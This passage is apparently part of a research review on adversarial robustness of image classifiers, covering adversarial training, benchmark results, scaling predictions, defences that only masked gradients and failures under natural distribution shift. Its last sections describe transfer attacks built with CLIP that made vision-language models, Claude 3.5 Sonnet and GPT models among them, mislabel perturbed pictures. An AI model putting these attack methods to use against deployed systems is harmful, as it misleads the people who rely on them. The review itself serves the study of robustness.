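4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next step makes new perturbations, because one that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

In standard training, a picture that the network labels correctly with high confidence hardly changes the weights, because its loss is already close to zero. In adversarial training, an attack can make the loss on the same picture large, so training on the attacked version changes the weights much more, toward values that would have resisted the attack.

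Bartoldson and colleagues also run the unaltered pictures through the network. Their loss, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and altered versions.

This makes training slow, because each step takes about nine times as much compute as a standard one. A standard step takes about as much compute as three forward passes through the network. Here, the ten PGD steps take about 20 passes' worth, the outputs for the unaltered pictures take one more, and the final loss and weight update take six, for a total of 27.

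### Why it should suppress faint patterns

The robust feature from the earlier example agrees with the true class by 0.6 on average in ordinary photographs and by 0.4 under attack. The non-robust feature's averages are 0.5 and −0.6. Suppose a network's score for the true class is u times the robust feature plus v times the non-robust one.

The average score on ordinary photographs is 0.6u + 0.5v, so standard training can raise it by increasing either weight. The average under attack is 0.4u − 0.6v, which any positive v lowers. A negative v is no better, because the second feature then counts against the true class even before the attack. Adversarial training should therefore push v toward zero, and the network loses a pattern that helped with ordinary photographs.

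If training works this way, the pixels that most affect a robust network's output should make more sense to people. Redgrave and Czajka cite two 2019 studies, one by Tsipras and colleagues and one by Etmann and colleagues, which found that maps of these pixels were easier to interpret for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones.

Pictures made with robust networks support the same conclusion. The pictures Ilyas and colleagues made with an adversarially trained network looked somewhat like their labelled classes, unlike those made with a standard network. Some attacks on Bartoldson's robust network also produced pictures in which people saw the wrong class.

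### The cost on ordinary pictures

Redgrave and Czajka trained two network designs with and without attacks, five times each, and tested them with AutoAttack. In the "partial" version of training with attacks, the attack did not change the most important pixels of each picture. WideResNet networks have more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet.

| Design and training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
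|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| ResNet-18, partial | 82.34% | 77.69% | 72.40% | 60.15% | 35.10% |
| WideResNet-34, standard | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-34, adversarial | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| WideResNet-34, partial | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

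Adversarial training lowered the WideResNet's clean accuracy by almost 10 points and the ResNet's by more than 17. Redgrave and Czajka designed the partial version on the theory that accuracy falls because the network loses useful non-robust features, and that it could keep some of them if the attack spared the pixels they depend on. With the partial version, the WideResNet's clean accuracy rose by 2 points and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by 9, which fits this theory.

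With the partial version, both figures rose for the ResNet-18, but this may not show a way around the trade-off, because the baseline, ordinary adversarial training, gave an unusually weak result. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% at 8/255 for a ResNet-18, using a method that takes less compute than ten-step training.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with published figures for standard training. For 41 of them he found a figure for exactly the same design, and the robust networks were on average 7.92 points less accurate, with gaps ranging from about 2 points to almost 16. Including closely related designs gave him 96 comparisons and an average gap of 7.59 points. These figures come from many laboratories with different training data and methods, so the gap isn't purely the effect of adversarial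 training. Redgrave and Czajka compared networks from a single laboratory and found a larger gap.

### The best networks so far

A 2019 network that RobustBench uses in its instructions correctly labels 59.53% of pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255. By 2023 the record was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures. Their network has 366 million weights, and they trained it on 500 million examples, including repeats. Most of these were CIFAR-10-style pictures generated by other networks.

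This network makes 632 mistakes on the 10,000 unaltered test pictures, more than twelve times as many as the best standard network, which makes about 50.

The top network in Bunzel's tables, at 75.28%, is Bartoldson's network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features. That figure is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is 73.10% for this network, slightly lower than for Bartoldson's original.

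*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson's network first on the leaderboard. According to Bunzel, the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in submitting CIFAR-10 results.

### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training pictures D. For perfect artificial pictures, one of the formulas is

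loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches 0.48. The accuracy then approaches 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. This predicted plateau is close to the researchers' estimate of how well people label the same attacked pictures. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 700 million times the roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ that the researchers' best network took. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

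The formulas worked well close to the data. They implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network less than a third the size on more pictures, using the same computation, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network.

The plateau is much less certain, because it depends on several assumptions:

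- **A constant term.** The formula includes a constant that no amount of scaling can reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula, whose constant of 0.52 gives a plateau of about 87%. Their simplest method fits a power law to the best result at each level of computation, and it has no plateau at all.
- **Perfect artificial pictures.** For one of their best generators, the constant rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The same conversion then gives a ceiling of about 84%.
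- **A straight line far beyond the data.** None of their networks scored above about 75%, so nobody knows whether the line between loss and accuracy stays straight up to 90%.
- **The same methods throughout.** Every network was a WideResNet trained with much the same recipe. A better design or training method could change all the constants, and the researchers themselves call for both.

The three methods also disagree well before the plateau. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and pictures from that same generator, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. On the straight line, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations could therefore be wrong by a very large factor, although it seems safe to conclude that making progress by scaling alone takes a great deal of compute.

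Two later studies also found diminishing returns for other kinds of robustness, though neither tests the 90% prediction. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that each doubling of the training data raised certified accuracy by less than the one before. Certified accuracy counts a picture only if a proof shows that no attack within the budget can succeed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that making a network ten times larger lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. Those attacks included random noise, masks and image corruptions.

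### Other kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation within one budget, so it doesn't train the network to resist perturbations outside that budget. When the budget is 8/255, no colour value in a training picture moves by more than 8 steps. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can move their values much further, for example by turning a black pixel white, which is a change of 255 steps.

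*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. In the hardest test, a network trained against L∞ perturbations classified only 7.4% of images correctly, and one trained against Euclidean perturbations classified 6.2% correctly. A network trained against attacks on a few pixels reached 31.9%. Robustness to L∞ or Euclidean perturbations evidently carries over poorly to attacks on a few pixels.

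Talluri describes a larger comparison by Dai and colleagues (2023), who tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst of these, the networks did worse than random guessing. That result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, because enough distortion would make people fail too. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks, robustness to the worst type of attack was 23.5 points lower than average robustness across types.

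A robust accuracy of 73.71% therefore applies to one kind of perturbation of one size. It is still an achievement, since standard networks fail even within that narrow range, but it isn't a general measure of how stable a network's classifications are.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many defences looked strong only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. These include defensive distillation and several defences that Croce and Hein retested. Talluri notes that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018.

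In diffusion purification, a more recent case, the defender uses a diffusion model to clean each picture before classifying it. The process is partly random, which makes its gradient hard to compute. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random trials. Once they corrected both, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defender cleaned each picture several times and took a majority vote.

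Adversarial training can fail in a similar way if the training attack is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for networks trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 61.58% under AutoAttack. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.89%, but robust accuracy was 0.00%.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) attributes this collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network resist the one-step attack without becoming robust in general. In one of Lin's experiments, with a budget of 16/255, the collapse came suddenly during the ninth pass through the training data. The fast method behind the 50.45% result for ResNet-18 collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard.

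MeanSparse looks like a milder case of the same problem. The attack that lowered its score computes the output with the real network, but replaces the operation MeanSparse adds with a smoother one when computing the gradient. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar drop for another network with MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Without MeanSparse, that network dropped only from 42.67% to 42.66% under the strongest attack known against it.

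We would expect a drop of only 0.01 points if adversarial training with many steps produces real robustness. Bartoldson's network scores 73.71% under both AutoAttack and the best known attack. The pictures that fool it are also evidence of robustness, because attacks often have to alter the visible object. If its gradient were merely hidden, an attack that got around this should succeed with the same faint patterns that fool standard networks. A future attack may still lower these scores, but a collapse to near zero seems unlikely.

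### The errors that remain

Bartoldson's network correctly labels 9,368 unaltered test pictures, but AutoAttack can make it mislabel 1,997 of them. In 727 of all the attacked pictures that fooled the network, people could no longer reliably recognise the original class. Even if all 727 are among the 1,997, that leaves 1,270 pictures that still showed their original class after a small perturbation changed the network's correct label. By this count, the network is still brittle for more than one in eight of the pictures it gets right.

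For robust networks in general, though, most errors under untargeted attack are between similar classes, such as cat and dog, and errors like mistaking a truck for a frog are rare. An attacker can still exploit close boundaries between classes that the network tends to confuse even without an attack. Networks of the same design behave very differently after adversarial training, so the absurd errors must depend heavily on the features that standard training leads a network to use, and aren't an unavoidable result of classifying 32×32-pixel pictures.

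## Does the weakness appear without an attacker, and in larger and newer models?

Attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers are limited evidence for two reasons. An attacker searches an enormous number of near copies of a photograph for one that the network misclassifies, and a camera is very unlikely to produce that copy by chance. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and many of the networks tested on them are old, so larger and newer models might not make such errors.

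### Two meanings of "brittle"

Robust accuracy measures worst-case failure, which means that at least one picture within the budget fools the network. Ordinary test sets measure average failure, which is the share of pictures the network gets wrong in a collection that nobody chose for its effect on that network. The two differ enormously for networks with standard training.

Researchers use "brittle" for both worst-case and average failure. A network that labels an attacked truck "frog" is brittle in the worst-case sense. Measuring average failure requires unattacked pictures.

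### A fresh test set

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new pictures, now called CIFAR-10.1, from the same web collection as the originals. They matched the mix of objects within each class, so that fire engines, for example, made up about the same share of the new test set as of the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more classifiers and found that accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on new CIFAR-10 pictures than on the original test set.

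| Classifier | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-28 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| An early network by Krizhevsky | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

The most recent networks lost the least accuracy on the new pictures. If researchers' years of tuning networks to the original test set had inflated the scores, these networks should have lost the most. Chance would account for only about 1.2 points of the drop. When Recht and colleagues added half of the new pictures to the training data, a VGG network's accuracy on the other half rose by at most half a point.

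The two test sets are so similar that a network trained to tell them apart was right at best 53.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The new pictures weren't harder for people in a small, preliminary study. Nine graduate students labelled roughly the 5% of each set that was hardest for classifiers, and on average they scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new pictures.

The most likely cause is a slight difference in which pictures the researchers kept. For ImageNet, they built three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how readily people had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Compared with the original pictures, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set and 2.1 points higher on another.

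Adversarial training made no difference to this kind of failure in the one such CIFAR-10 network that Recht's group tested. Its result fell almost exactly on the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. But the line is steep, so a robust network that loses 8 points of clean accuracy would lose about 13.5 points on CIFAR-10.1 if it also lay on the line.

These drops are far smaller than the drop to zero under attack. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the extra errors were absurd or ordinary confusions, such as between truck and automobile.

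### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced tests of how well classifiers handle pictures degraded in ordinary ways. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019) describes the CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, which adds effects such as noise, weather and compression. The score is a network's average accuracy across all effects and severities. People can usually see these effects, and they are not chosen to fool a particular network.

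On the ImageNet version, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets. They also found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations, so a method can reduce average failure without preventing worst-case failure.

Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10-C. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that the adversarially trained networks in their public collection tended to do significantly better, especially those trained against Euclidean perturbations. Adversarial training also helps on video. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) includes two tests of whether ImageNet networks stay correct across neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks did 6.7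 and 4.9 points better on these tests than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much as an attacked picture differs from its original.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at recognizing pictures that belong to none of its classes, which should receive low confidence. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers, textures and photographs from CIFAR-100. Networks trained against L∞ attacks were worse than standard ones at separating these from CIFAR-10 pictures, while networks trained against Euclidean attacks did about as well as standard ones.

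### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Average and worst-case failure are not independent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the network mislabelled. If the boundary were flat, as it is for a linear score, this share would fix the Euclidean distance from the original picture to the nearest error:

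distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left, which is about −2.33 for 1%. If a network mislabels 1% of the copies of an image with noise of σ = 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps), the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away from the image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, because small changes to 3,072 pixel values add up to a large distance. Even a 1% error rate in a noise test therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy, and well within the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5.

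Real boundaries aren't flat, but for most of the images Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest error they could find was at about the distance this formula predicts. The two-class networks fit the linear approximation less well, probably in part because the attack on them was cruder than the PGD search Ford's group used.

In one example, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture lay about 2.22 from the original, and the network labelled 0.21% of them "frog". A targeted attack reached "frog" at a distance of 0.159, within a factor of two of the predicted distance. In a flat slice through the space of pictures, the error from noise and the error from the attack lay in the same connected region, and the attack had found a nearer part of it.

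Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds whatever the shape of a classifier's boundaries. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1, a classifier can mislabel at most about 3 in 10 million copies if half of them are to lie more than 0.5 from any error. The theorem covers only noisy pictures, so a clean photograph could still be far from any error.

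Adversarial training raised both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Training on noisy pictures also raised both, but it raised noise tolerance more and distance less than adversarial training did. The two-class networks had gained little from noise in training, but that noise was much weaker.

Ordinary use will hardly ever produce the exact picture an attacker finds. But the objection assumes that this picture is an isolated case, which is usually false for these networks. The errors that ordinary noise occasionally causes are enough to predict that the picture exists.

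### Larger pictures and newer designs

Larger pictures may well make attacks easier. An ImageNet network typically receives 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values. With that many values, the attack's advantage over random noise in the linear example would grow from about 55 times to about 388 times. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception v3, which needed only one brightness step, is consistent with this.

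Defended ImageNet networks are also still vulnerable. The 30 robust networks Bunzel lists, published up to 2024, correctly label an average of 73.12% of unaltered pictures and 46.69% of attacked ones, even though the usual attack budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. The ten most robust average 77.94% on unaltered pictures, while the best standard network reaches 91%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so its scores aren't directly comparable with CIFAR-10's.

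In the 2010s, better architectures alone brought only minuscule gains in robustness to the fast gradient sign method, according to a comparison of several network designs in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

CLIP, the network that matches pictures to text, is a more serious test of the objection because it learned from a far broader collection of captioned pictures. But *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that if a kind of distortion was rare in CLIP's training data, even a very mild version could lower its average accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch, with no attacker involved. Further training on that distortion improved CLIP's robustness significantly.

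### Perturbations made with CLIP

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to attack other networks. For each target class they made a single perturbation, without using the attacked networks or their training data, and added it to every picture. With a budget of 32/255, the "ship" perturbation moved pictures into that class 96.51% of the time on average across 27 CIFAR-10 networks, and the "bicycle" perturbation succeeded 94.52% of the time on average across 27 CIFAR-100 networks. For 23 ImageNet networks and the target "hen", the average was 67.14%, or 95.43% if "hen" only had to be among the top five labels.

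Success on CIFAR-10 depended on the target. The table shows the average over seven families of network and the family with the lowest rate.

| Target class | Average success | Lowest family |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 98.45% | 95.96% (Swin) |
| Cat | 96.33% | 92.92% (ShuffleNet) |
| Automobile | 95.63% | 92.59% (ShuffleNet) |
| Horse | 90.56% | 80.85% (VGG) |
| Dog | 90.05% | 80.70% (ShuffleNet) |

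Many of these errors must be absurd. When the target was "truck", the networks labelled more than 97% of the animal pictures "truck" on average, even assuming that every failure was on an animal. How easy a target was to reach did not depend simply on whether it was an animal or a vehicle, since "cat" was slightly easier than "automobile".

The budget is four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, though. The success rate fell to 92.9% at 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Ten volunteers, all experts in adversarial robustness, found the perturbations largely visible at 32/255. But their accuracy in naming the object fell by less than 10% as the perturbations grew stronger, so the original labels mostly still fit.

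Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Xu and colleagues show that transfer can be improved, at least with larger perturbations. Their search applied random rotations, shifts and other edits at every step. Without these edits, success on four ImageNet networks dropped to between 0.42% and 11.52%. The successful perturbations therefore seem to contain patterns that survive such edits, which fits Crawford and colleagues' evidence that features are more stable than bugs.

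Adversarial training gave considerable protection. The attack reached its target only 14.7% to 30.4% of the time on 13 defended CIFAR-10 networks, all of which used adversarial training in some form.

### Systems that can answer freely

A CIFAR-10 network has to output one of ten labels, but a vision-language model takes pictures and text and replies in text, so it can describe a picture or give an uncertain answer. Xu and colleagues perturbed 100 ImageNet pictures toward "hen" at 16/255 and asked three vision-language models (two from OpenAI, plus Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to classify each one concisely.

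| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The target and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

Claude described a picture of a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh as a young chicken, and GPT-4 described it as a hen in a cage. Models can therefore still give absurd labels when they don't have to choose from a list.

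Xu and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. That seems generous, because an answer that also names the real object is only partly wrong. If only the first row counts, GPT-4o made the absurd error in about one case in six. In another quarter of cases, it identified something artificial over the picture. None of the five kinds of answer is a refusal to name anything, so the study offers no evidence that these models avoid the error by declining to answer.

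The result depended heavily on the attack. Four earlier methods succeeded against these three models only 1% to 11% of the time, so someone who tried only those would have concluded that the models were fairly safe.

All three models came out before 2025, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Newer models may detect such perturbations more often, as GPT-4o did compared with GPT-4. But Xu and colleagues had no access to the three models' inner workings. An attacker with a copy of a model could use its gradient and would probably succeed with smaller changes.
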